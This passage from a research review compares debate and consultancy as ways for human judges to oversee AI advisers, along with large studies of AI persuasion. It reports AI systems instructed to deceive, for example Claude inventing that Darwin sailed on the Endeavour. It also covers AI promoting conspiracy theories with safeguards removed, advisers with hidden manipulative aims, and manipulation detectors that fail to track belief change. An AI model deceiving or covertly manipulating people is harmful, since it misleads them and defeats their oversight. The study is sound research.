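Pooling judges' opening and final reports can make their final verdicts look better calibrated than they are. Nearly all judges started close to 50%, which was well calibrated because they knew nothing yet. Suppose 100 final verdicts, all given with more than 60% confidence, have an ECE of 0.16. Adding 100 opening reports of 50%, half of which count as correct, cuts the pooled ECE to 0.08, although the final verdicts are unchanged.

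Long sessions also count more than short ones. A judge who says 90% for the wrong answer in four rounds adds four errors to the plot, though she was misled only once. Human consultancies ran longer than human debates, so repeated errors could affect the consultancy plot more. The final ECEs are noisier but measure the calibration of the verdicts a supervisor would use.

### One adviser makes judges surer

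Rahman and colleagues found a larger difference between debate and consultancy in their COVID-19 experiment, with final Brier scores of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Consultancy judges were right 60% of the time, but they would have scored better by reporting 50% on every claim, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

Final accuracy accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.104 difference between the debate and consultancy Brier scores, and confidence accounts for about 0.07. If every debate judge had reported 70.1%, the group's final accuracy, the debate score would have been 0.210. The same calculation for consultancy gives 0.240. The confidence share depends on how the researchers turned ratings into probabilities, so it is less certain than the difference in accuracy.

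Rahman and colleagues also found that, among mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer, confidence rose by 20.0 points after consultancy and 9.9 after debate. Among sceptical judges who were right both times, it rose by 16.7 points after debate and 10.4 after consultancy. Both differences were significant at the 5% level, but eight such comparisons were possible (four transitions in each belief group), so one of the two could be a chance result.

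In the study of unfamiliar technologies by Carro and colleagues, consultancy raised average confidence from 57.4 to 73.4 out of 100, while accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58.2 to 67.9, and accuracy also rose. The table shows how far average confidence exceeded accuracy under two interpretations of the ratings, one as probabilities and the other as a scale from 0 for a guess to 100 for certainty.

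| Excess of confidence over accuracy, in points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, rating as a probability | 17 | 10 |
| Debate, 0 as a guess | 38 | 26 |
| Consultancy, rating as a probability | 6 | 25 |
| Consultancy, 0 as a guess | 27 | 38 |

On either reading, overconfidence fell after debate and rose after consultancy. The fall is less convincing than the rise, because the debate group's low starting accuracy was probably due to chance. If the group had started at 50%, its overconfidence would have risen from 8 to 10 points on the first reading and fallen from 29 to 26 points on the second.

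These averages also combine two groups of judges who differed in calibration. After debate, judges whose general belief about the technology was true had an average confidence of 66 and were right 70% of the time. Those whose general belief was false were more confident, with an average of 70, but were right 44% of the time.

Discussing a debate in small groups had a similar effect to talking to a consultant. Judges' average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1, while their accuracy stayed at about 62%. They may have felt reassured when others agreed with them, without learning anything new.

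### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Overconfident judges can still be useful if they are right more often when they are more confident. A supervisor could then accept the confident verdicts and send the others for a second opinion. Researchers test this by setting a confidence threshold and measuring both the accuracy of the judgments above it and coverage, the share of all judgments that are above it.

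Carro and colleagues measured accuracy at different confidence thresholds among people who had read a debate but not yet discussed it, including those who discussed it later. Accuracy was 61.3% overall, 74.0% among people with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% among the 27.6% of people with a confidence of at least 85. These percentages are consistent with a pool of 217 people, in which 45 of the 60 people at the highest threshold were right. The other 157 would then have been right about 56% of the time.

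That is a difference of 19 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 32, so confidence gave some indication of accuracy, but the judges weren't well calibrated. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more were wrong a quarter of the time. Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 discarded more verdicts but improved accuracy by only one point, and neither threshold would have given a supervisor 90% accuracy.

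Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found no such benefit in their detective-story debates, where one side usually used a rhetorical trick. Accuracy didn't differ meaningfully by confidence, and judges who gave one of the two highest ratings on the seven-point scale were right less than half the time. Across all the debates, 107 of 369 judges gave those ratings, including 86 of the 297 who read a manipulated debate. Since judges overall were right about 52% of the time, this suggests that confident judges were no more accurate than the rest, though it isn't strong evidence that they were less accurate.

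#### Why the two studies disagree

Chance seems an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. If the observed rate is close to the true one, the confident detective-story judges were probably right no more than 60% of the time, while the interval for Carro and colleagues' confident judges starts at about 63%. The strictness of the filter doesn't explain the disagreement either, because the top two ratings covered 29% of the detective-story judges and a threshold of 85 covered almost the same share in the other study. Payment doesn't explain it, since neither team describes rewarding judges for reporting their confidence honestly.

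The choice of questions is a more plausible explanation for the mismatch between judges' confidence and accuracy. For each detective story, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers of the mystery website had found most suspicious. Accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest, where most judges must have found the case against the innocent suspect stronger. People are usually more confident when the evidence seems to point clearly to one answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose confident judges are right 80% of the time on a fair story and 20% of the time on a misleading one. If researchers pool equal numbers from both, confident judges are right half the time, and confidence looks uninformative even though it was strongly related to accuracy in each story.

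The tricks may also have made judges confident for reasons unrelated to the truth. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away. Among the human judges, each extra point of confidence went with 19% higher odds of siding with the manipulated debater, so the odds nearly tripled from the lowest rating to the highest, though the trend was barely significant (p = .048). The tricks wouldn't have lowered accuracy much overall, because they supported the culprit's accuser and the innocent suspect's accuser equally often.

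In Carro and colleagues' debates, by contrast, the honest debater could use facts from outside the transcript. An AI arguing that supersonic airliners existed could name Concorde and the year it entered service. The detective-story debaters worked from the same fixed set of clues, so the honest debater had less of an advantage. Some of Carro and colleagues' judges may also have known a little about the technology beforehand, and the filter may have partly selected for such judges.

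Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues have released their participants' responses, so other researchers could test the first explanation by comparing confidence and accuracy within each story. If that explanation is right, filtering works when the better-looking argument is usually true and backfires when it is usually false. A skilled dishonest adviser would try to make the false argument look better, and a supervisor with no answer key couldn't easily tell whether this had happened.

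#### Confidence before the debate

A supervisor might also use judges' initial confidence to decide who most needs to read a debate. In Carro and colleagues' data, accuracy rose about 4 points more among people who began with low confidence than among those who began with high confidence, but the difference was not significant at any of the three cut-offs tested. Rahman and colleagues report that judges with initial ratings of 0 to 40 were right 76.7% of the time after debate, compared with 70.7% for those who began at 70 or above. The 0-to-40 group is small, so this is weak evidence that doubtful judges learn more.

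### What can pass for good or bad calibration

These comparisons all assume that judges report the confidence they feel and that researchers and judges interpret the scale the same way. When either assumption fails, a badly calibrated judge can look well calibrated, or the reverse. The table gives three invented cases in which a judge uses 0 for a guess and 100 for certainty, but researchers treat her ratings as probabilities.

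| Rating | What she means | Share right | How she looks | How she really is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 60% | 40 points underconfident | Calibrated |
| 60 | 80% | 60% | Calibrated | 20 points overconfident |
| 80 | 90% | 80% | Calibrated | 10 points overconfident |

Risk aversion can mislead researchers in the same way. The risk-averse judge who believed 75% but reported 66% looked underconfident when her belief was accurate. If she is right on only 66% of such questions, she is overconfident, but her report makes her look calibrated. The pull towards the middle in the urn experiments, whatever its cause, would have the same effect. A judge who believed 80%, reported 71% and was right 71% of the time would look calibrated despite being overconfident.

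Both distortions make people look less sure than they are, so neither can create overconfidence near the top of the scale, and both may hide some of it. Judges in Carro and colleagues' study who gave ratings of 85 or more were overconfident by at least 10 points if the ratings were probabilities, and by at least 17 if a rating of 0 meant a guess. The seven-point scale in the detective study has no agreed conversion to percentages, but any sensible one would put the top two ratings well above 50%.

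Apparent underconfidence is easier to produce by accident. Judges of the human hidden-story debates looked underconfident when they reported less than 90% confidence, perhaps because the bar graph of possible scores encouraged them to stay near the middle. But consultancy judges saw the same graph and looked overconfident in the same range, so the graph can't explain why the formats differed.

Researchers could also use the bags of coloured balls that can correct for risk attitudes to learn how each judge uses a confidence scale. If a judge rates her confidence in guessing a ball's colour at 0 when half the balls are red, and at 60 when 80 out of 100 are red, she is using 0 for a pure guess and 100 for certainty. Researchers can then convert her later ratings to probabilities before they calculate an ECE.

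## Belief shift and accuracy in large persuasion studies

Few of the debate and consultancy experiments had more than a few hundred human judges, which is why many of their results have wide intervals. Persuasion studies have recruited thousands or tens of thousands of people, enough to measure a change of one or two points. But most of them study political attitudes, which have no correct answers to score against, so even the largest can't show whether anyone became more accurate.

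### Changes in political attitudes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. In the average condition, the AI raised agreement with its assigned stance by 9.4 points relative to a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to focus on facts and evidence, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive.

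In 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with people who had some skill or experience in persuasion. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three measured agreement with British policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the results with those of a control group who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
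|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash bonuses, yet the AI beat them by 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

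The measured size of these effects depends partly on what the control group does. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers assigned the AI one position for some participants, the opposite position for others, and no position for a third group. People in the control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. Opinions moved in a pro-feminist direction even when the AI had no assigned position. Using that third group as the control would have underestimated the effect of the pro-feminist AI and overestimated the effect of the AI assigned the opposite position.

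### Why checking claims does not measure listeners' accuracy

Many of the claims an AI makes in support of a policy stance can be checked, even though the stance itself has no correct answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 such claims from 0 to 100, and counted those rated 50 or below as inaccurate. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

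The settings that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift attitudes by 15.9 points. They also estimated that 29.7% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate under this combination, compared with 16.0% in the average condition.

People who heard the most persuasive AI did not necessarily end up worse informed, because the AI made about four times as many claims in those conditions. Multiplying the published averages gives a rough count of what each listener heard.

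| | Claims per conversation | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average condition | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Most persuasive conditions | 22.1 | 15.5 | 6.6 |

Listeners in the most persuasive conditions heard roughly seven times as many false claims and three times as many true ones. Someone who believed every claim would have picked up more of both. Whether a listener ended up better informed overall depends on which claims they believed, which they already believed, and how much each one mattered.

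Accurate claims can also lead to a false conclusion. If an adviser mentions the crack in the Harrow bridge's deck but not that the crack was repaired, a fact-checker who rates each claim separately could rate them all accurate, even as the listener becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

Researchers also cannot assume that listeners discount false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, so asking people how much they learned cannot replace testing them.

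A fairly simple test could directly measure participants' factual accuracy, even when the main question is a matter of opinion. For example, after a conversation about whether to rebuild a bridge, researchers could ask participants how likely it is that each of several statements is true, including some the AI had made. They could then compare the participants' Brier scores with those of a control group.

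The AI's persuasiveness may not come from false claims. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its effect on attitudes did not significantly increase. The researchers take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims. If so, developers might be able to make a persuasive AI more truthful without making it much less persuasive, at least on political issues, where both sides usually have many true facts to cite.

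### A quiz with truthful and deceptive persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues ran a quiz with an answer key. Of their 1,242 participants, 888 took the quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone, and the rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned more for winning people over. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's advice might or might not help.

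The deceptive persuaders made things up freely. On a question about whether Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage on the *Beagle*, a human persuader said that Darwin had sailed on the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude told another quiz taker that Darwin's ship was the *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* had belonged to Captain Cook.

| | Claude | Human persuaders |
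|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers followed truthful advice | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Quiz takers followed deceptive advice | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Right answers after truthful advice | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Right answers after deceptive advice | 55.1% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when its advice was truthful and lowered it more when its advice was deceptive. People also followed Claude's advice more often than they followed human persuaders' advice, by 10.3 points when the advice was deceptive and 3.5 points when it was truthful. The gap was smaller for truthful advice partly because nearly everyone already followed it.

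#### Two estimates of accuracy

With only two possible answers, listeners who follow truthful advice should be right and those who follow deceptive advice should be wrong. On that assumption, the first two rows of the table are enough to calculate accuracy for any share of questions on which the persuader tells the truth, as in a consultancy. If that share were 50%, Claude's listeners would be right (88.6 + 54.3)/2 = 71.5% of the time and the human persuaders' listeners 74.9%. Claude's listeners would be more accurate than the human persuaders' listeners only if Claude told the truth on more than about 75% of questions.

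The results differ for measured accuracy, shown in the last two rows. At a 50% honesty rate, Claude's listeners were right 68.8% of the time and the human persuaders' listeners 70.2%. The honesty rate at which Claude overtakes human persuaders falls to about 62%.

The forecasting questions probably explain much of the discrepancy. About a third of the quiz asked about future events, such as whether a stock index would close higher on a given day. Claude was told to treat the outcome it thought more likely as the correct answer. When its guess was wrong, quiz takers who followed its "truthful" advice got the question wrong, and those who followed its "deceptive" advice got it right.

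That can't be the whole explanation, because a gap remains on questions with known answers, where quiz takers followed truthful human persuaders 89.8% of the time but got 85.4% right. The researchers may have counted unanswered questions as wrong, which would produce such a gap.

The measured figures better reflect what happened to the quiz takers because they come from the answers people gave. The figures based on following advice are closer to what would happen if every truthful persuader knew the answer.

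#### The honesty rate at which an adviser breaks even

An adviser who is truthful on some questions and deceptive on others raises accuracy on the first kind and lowers it on the second. The two effects cancel when the honesty rate equals

loss when deceptive / (loss when deceptive + gain when truthful).

The table applies this to the measured accuracy in the first study and in a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3. People who took the follow-up quiz alone got 75.3% right.

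| Comparison | Gain when truthful, in points | Loss when deceptive, in points | Break-even honesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuaders and answering alone | 7.8 | 7.8 | 50% |
| Claude and answering alone | 12.2 | 15.1 | 55% |
| DeepSeek and answering alone | 8.3 | 17.5 | 68% |
| Claude and human persuaders | 4.4 | 7.3 | 62% |

These rates are imprecise. Rough 95% intervals, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, are 43% to 67% for Claude compared with answering alone and about 40% to 85% for Claude compared with human persuaders. At a 50% honesty rate, Claude's listeners did 1.5 points worse than people working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

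The break-even rate also depends on how much people already know. Someone who would get 75% of the questions right alone has 25 points to gain from a truthful adviser and 75 to lose to a deceptive one. Liu, Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the quiz takers' high starting accuracy may have made deception look more powerful than truthful persuasion. On questions as obscure as those in the hidden-story debates, an adviser would have more to contribute, and the break-even rate would probably be lower.

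An ordinary assistant that tries to answer trivia questions correctly should easily tell the truth more than 68% of the time. A break-even rate is more informative about an AI whose operator sometimes wants to mislead people, but it treats every false statement as equally bad. An operator who tells the truth about 95 minor matters and lies about five important ones would still far exceed that rate.

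#### Learning to doubt the AI

The share of quiz takers who followed Claude's deceptive advice fell by 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed its truthful advice did not change significantly. If the decline was steady, Claude misled about 53% of quiz takers on the first question and 39% on the tenth. Human persuaders showed no such decline.

The researchers suggest that people learned from catching Claude in a mistake. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Some of this difference may arise because people who know enough to catch one lie will probably catch others. But differences in knowledge wouldn't explain why deception became less effective over the ten questions.

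The reason people followed Claude more than human persuaders is less clear. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and used more words of total certainty, such as "definitely" and "completely". A statistical analysis by Liu, Salvi and colleagues linked those certainty words to Claude's advantage. In the experiments on political attitudes, however, the AI used fewer such words than human persuaders and was still more persuasive, so sounding certain can't be a general explanation.

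### Conspiracy theories

Changes in belief about conspiracy theories are easier to score for accuracy than changes in policy stances, but harder than changes in answers to trivia questions. Most popular conspiracy theories are false, so a drop in belief usually counts as a gain in accuracy. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with AI could durably reduce such beliefs. Later experiments have tested whether this works when little evidence is available, and whether AI can increase the beliefs just as easily.

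#### Lowering belief in new theories

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) describe experiments they ran within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 people after the first event and 1,042 after the second, all of whom suspected a conspiracy, and asked them to describe it in their own words. One group then talked to an AI that argued against the theory, another read a list of known facts, and a third talked to an AI about an unrelated topic.

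On a scale from 0 to 100, arguing with the AI lowered belief in the theory by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with the unrelated chat. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. The second comparison separates the effect of a tailored conversation from that of reading the facts.

Researchers can't treat all of these reductions as gains in accuracy, because the truth was still unclear. Belief that "hidden or undisclosed factors" lay behind the attempt on Trump fell by 7.6 points when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. A person could reasonably have thought that some relevant facts were still undisclosed. The AI used less evidence in these conversations than in ones about older conspiracy theories, and spent more time advising caution. That may have been good advice, but the experiment took place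 a week after the event, when researchers had no settled answer against which to score the people who took it.

#### Raising belief in old ones

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. They left out a control group because similar earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted about something else. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the direction of a person's shift is a good guide to whether they became more accurate.

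| Model and instructions | Change when AI argued against the theory | Change when AI argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 points | +11.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 points | +4.6 points |

In the first two experiments, the AI was on average about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. But debunking convinced a small group to give up their theory almost completely, while promotion made many people take theirs a little more seriously. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

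Belief shifts of equal size don't have equal effects on a proper score. Suppose someone's rating is a real credence, she starts at 55, the average in the first experiment, and the theory is false, so her Brier penalty is 0.30. If the AI lowers her credence by 12.1 points, the penalty falls by 0.12. If it raises her credence by 13.6 points, the penalty rises by 0.17. An AI that argued each way half the time would leave her slightly less accurate on average, and it would have to argue against the theory about 59% of the time to keep her average penalty at 0.30. The upward shift has the larger effect mainly because the Brier penalty rises faster as confidence in a false claim grows.

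The third row of the table shows the problem with relying on fact-checks. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims it made in support of conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but people's belief in the theories still rose by an average of 4.6 points. Some of that rise may be due to the remaining false claims, but most of what these people heard was accurate.

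In the first two experiments, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it. This may be because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the AI was agreeing with them when it promoted one. Developers who used these ratings to choose between the two versions would have picked the one that made people less accurate.

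Newer models may be more likely to refuse to promote conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost always did. A refusal prevents the harm, but we can't learn from it how people would respond to a similarly capable model without the safeguard.

### Advisers with hidden incentives

In all these experiments, the AI openly argued for a position. People asking for everyday advice usually don't expect an argument and may not look for a motive. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) studied this situation with 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each participant chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100. For the investment question, the belief was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the risk is high. Participants then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages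 with GPT-4o and rated the belief again.

The researchers varied the AI's aim. For some participants, it had a hidden aim that would benefit its owner, such as selling something or keeping people dependent on it. For others, the hidden aim was to benefit the user, and for a third group the AI had no hidden aim. In some conditions, the AI also had personal information about the participant.

The researchers then applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasive quality to the conversations. The scores did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, though some consistently predicted too much change and others too little.

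Like fact-checks, the detectors grade what the AI wrote and don't measure whether it changed anyone's beliefs. A clumsy sales pitch may contain several manipulative tactics and convince nobody, while a mild suggestion from a trusted adviser may change someone's mind. A low score therefore isn't good evidence that people's beliefs stayed the same, though a detector could still be useful for enforcing a rule against manipulative tactics, whether or not they work.

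The lack of correlation may also be partly due to the outcome measure, which was the size of each person's belief change regardless of direction. People don't give identical ratings when they answer the same question twice. If their ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average absolute change between two ratings will be about 11 points even when the AI has no influence. This noise makes any real relationship harder to detect. The measure also treats a person who moved away from the AI's hidden aim the same as one who moved towards it.

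Even a signed measure wouldn't show a change in accuracy here. Two of the statements, that companies generally act in users' best interests and that AI can provide emotional support, are too imprecise to have a clear answer. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) that came closer to measuring harm. In that experiment, an AI with hidden manipulative aims moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions, and the hidden aim alone worked nearly as well as explicit psychological tactics.

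### How long the changes last

The effects on political attitudes fade considerably. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study kept between 36% and 42% of the original effect. In the 2026 experiments, people kept about 14% of the AI's effect after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. These results are consistent with a gradual decline, though the two studies used different models and issues. In the 2026 study's fourth experiment, the AI increased charitable donations more than canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

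Evidence is mixed on whether scepticism about one conspiracy theory carries over to new events, which is a harder test than whether people still doubt the original theory. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested this by contacting participants again after new events. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a gunman hid on his property. People who had debated a theory about the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second incident. But a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no significant effect on beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan (−0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4). General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower, which was only just significant (p = .044).

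We know less about how long AI-induced false beliefs last, because responsible researchers correct them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. People misled outside an experiment would rarely get such an immediate and specific correction, accompanied by an admission of deceit.

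Liu, Salvi and colleagues didn't test their quiz takers again either. If people remember a true answer longer than an invented one, perhaps because they come across it elsewhere, the break-even honesty rate would be lower after a month than at the end of the quiz. It would be higher if they forgot the explanation but remembered the lie. Testing this would require following both groups without correcting the false answers, at least for a while, which is hard to justify for anything more important than trivia.

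### Combining results from different measures

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuasion from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found that AI and humans were almost equally persuasive, with an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour (interval −0.05 to 0.09).

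The result is compatible with the AI's later victory over elite debaters. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, before either of the large studies of political attitudes appeared. Most of their comparisons involved a single written message instead of a conversation, and five of the 12 used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The results also varied widely, and about 76% of the variation came from real differences between studies rather than sampling error, so the average may not describe any particular use of AI.

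Some of that variation may come from what the studies measured. The 12 comparisons used attitude change, agreement, policy support, intended behaviour, compliance with advice and ratings of how effective a message seemed. Hölbling and colleagues put these on a common scale by dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the outcome, but a difference of a third of a standard deviation in how effective a message seems still doesn't mean the same thing as an equal difference in what people do.

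Converting to standard deviations can also make similar changes look different. In the Trump experiment, the AI lowered belief in people's own theories by 6.95 points and belief in a general cover-up by 6.96 points. These became effects of 0.38 and 0.27 standard deviations, because people's initial ratings of the cover-up were more spread out. Choosing participants who start with similar views makes the converted effect larger. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure about a theory, so their 12.1-point reduction became an effect of 1.06 standard deviations. Compared with the Trump experiment's result for people's own theories, that is about 1.7 times as large in points and 2.8 times as large in standard deviations.

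None of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis measured accuracy. For the quiz, the meta-analysis uses the rate at which people followed their persuader. This rate was 7.6 points higher for Claude than for the human persuaders, or about 0.38 standard deviations. But in the same quiz, with truthful and deceptive advice weighted equally, people advised by Claude were 1.5 points less accurate than those advised by humans.

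## What an accuracy gain shows about legitimate influence

Even if talking to Claude had helped the quiz takers get more right answers overall, that would not show that its influence was acceptable. An influence can lead someone to the truth and still be one that she would object to if she knew how it worked. An influence is legitimate, in the sense used here, if it changes a judgment through reasons and evidence that the judge would endorse if she were better informed, and not through manipulation.

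The argument from accuracy to legitimacy then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The interaction raised the judge's expected score.
2. A better-informed judge would endorse a change of that kind.
3. Therefore, the influence was legitimate.

### What the premises claim

Researchers can test the first premise, but only on average across the questions, judges and advisers in their experiment. A group's score can rise while some of its members go from right to wrong, and a judge can improve under one proper scoring rule and get worse under another. Suppose, though, that the score has risen on every reasonable measure.

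The second premise depends on what the better-informed judge knows. If she has learned only the correct answer, she will welcome any shift towards it, whatever caused it. The premise is then true but adds nothing to the first one. If she has also learned how the adviser moved her, she may object, and we can't determine from her score whether she would. The conclusion needs this second reading, because legitimacy depends on the reasons and evidence that changed her mind as well as on the answer she reached.

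In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) calls an AI's statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. People are in semi-ideal conditions when they have all the relevant information and enough time to think about it. Tarsney wants the conditions to be realistic enough that researchers can put people in them and see what they believe. In the Harrow bridge experiment, researchers could give some judges the whole inspection report and an afternoon to study it, then compare their credences with those of people who had only heard the adviser.

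This standard differs from an accuracy standard, even though informed judges will usually be right. Tarsney explicitly rejects an objective standard, on which speech is deceptive when it leads people to believe something false or contrary to the evidence. A system might meet that objective standard while concealing evidence about vaccine side effects so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, and its listeners' accuracy could well improve. Tarsney objects that permitting this would in practice mean building AI systems to promote the beliefs of their developers or regulators.

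He also asks what an informed person would endorse for her actual, uninformed self, not what the informed person would do in her place. The difference matters for credences because a judge who has read the inspection report can be nearly certain that the river closed the bridge, but might still not want her earlier self to have been nearly certain after hearing one unsupported assertion.

### Cases in which the score improves

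The table gives five invented cases from the Harrow bridge experiment, in which answer A, that the river washed away the gravel, is correct.

| What the adviser does | Credence in the correct answer | Brier penalty | Would the judge endorse the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a quotation that supports the truth | 50% to 90% | 0.25 to 0.01 | No |
| Uses a confident manner that would have worked for either answer | 50% to 90% | 0.25 to 0.01 | Probably not |
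| Gives true but selective facts | 50% to 90% on this question, 50% to 20% on the next | 0.25 to 0.01, then 0.25 to 0.64 | Not once she saw what was missing |
| Confuses a judge who was sure of the wrong answer | 10% to 50% | 0.81 to 0.25 | No |
| Shows her honest evidence that happens to mislead | 50% to 20% | 0.25 to 0.64 | Yes |

#### A fabricated quotation

In the first case, the adviser for A invents a quotation from the inspection report, in which a diver describes an empty space under the piers. The judge can't see the report, and no software checks the quotation. If she later learns that the adviser made it up, she will stop treating it as a reason to believe A, even if the real report persuades her that A is correct.

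Tarsney defines semi-ideal conditions relative to a particular question, so his test gives a different result for each of the two questions here. The invented line moves the judge towards the belief she would endorse under those conditions about why the bridge closed, but away from the one she would endorse about what the report contains. An experiment that scores only the first question records a large gain in accuracy.

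Several philosophers' accounts of manipulation cover this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Massimo Renzo's view that manipulation interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Renzo is writing about action, but the second description also fits the judge's belief. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short of those ideals. A false belief falls short, and the judge now has one about the report.

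Veritists, who care only about accuracy, can reply that if truth is the aim of inquiry, the judge got what she was looking for. From that gain they can subtract her false belief about the quotation and the later mistakes she will make because she now trusts the adviser's quotations too much. The dispute is over whether anything is still wrong once we have counted every loss of accuracy. Someone who thinks the judge was entitled to weigh real evidence will say yes, even if the lie never leads her to believe another falsehood.

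#### An adviser that could have sold either answer

Suppose an adviser's confident manner raises a judge's credence in whatever answer it defends from 50% to 90%. Here the adviser defends A, which is correct, so the judge's score improves, but she would have been just as sure of the cracked deck if the adviser had defended that.

A persuasion method that works equally well for correct and incorrect answers would still show a large accuracy gain in an experiment where the adviser only defends correct answers. Assigning the adviser to each of the two answers half the time would expose the problem, because judges' accuracy would stay at 50%.

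An adviser that can argue for a falsehood can still influence people legitimately. Pupils who follow a valid proof have learned the theorem properly, even if their teacher could have deceived them with a bogus one. Legitimacy depends on whether the adviser could have offered the same kind of support for the wrong answer. It could have argued for B just as confidently, but it couldn't have produced a genuine quotation from the report that identifies the deck as the cause. For the same reason, GPT-4o was about as successful at promoting conspiracy theories as at opposing them, but this doesn't show that its arguments against them were bad.

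Moti Gorin's account of manipulation comes close to this distinction. He thinks manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if it uses the target's ability to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many kinds of reason, including moral and prudential ones, and that the account doesn't settle which ones count. This is less of a problem for factual debates, where the relevant reasons are evidence about which answer is correct.

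#### Selective facts

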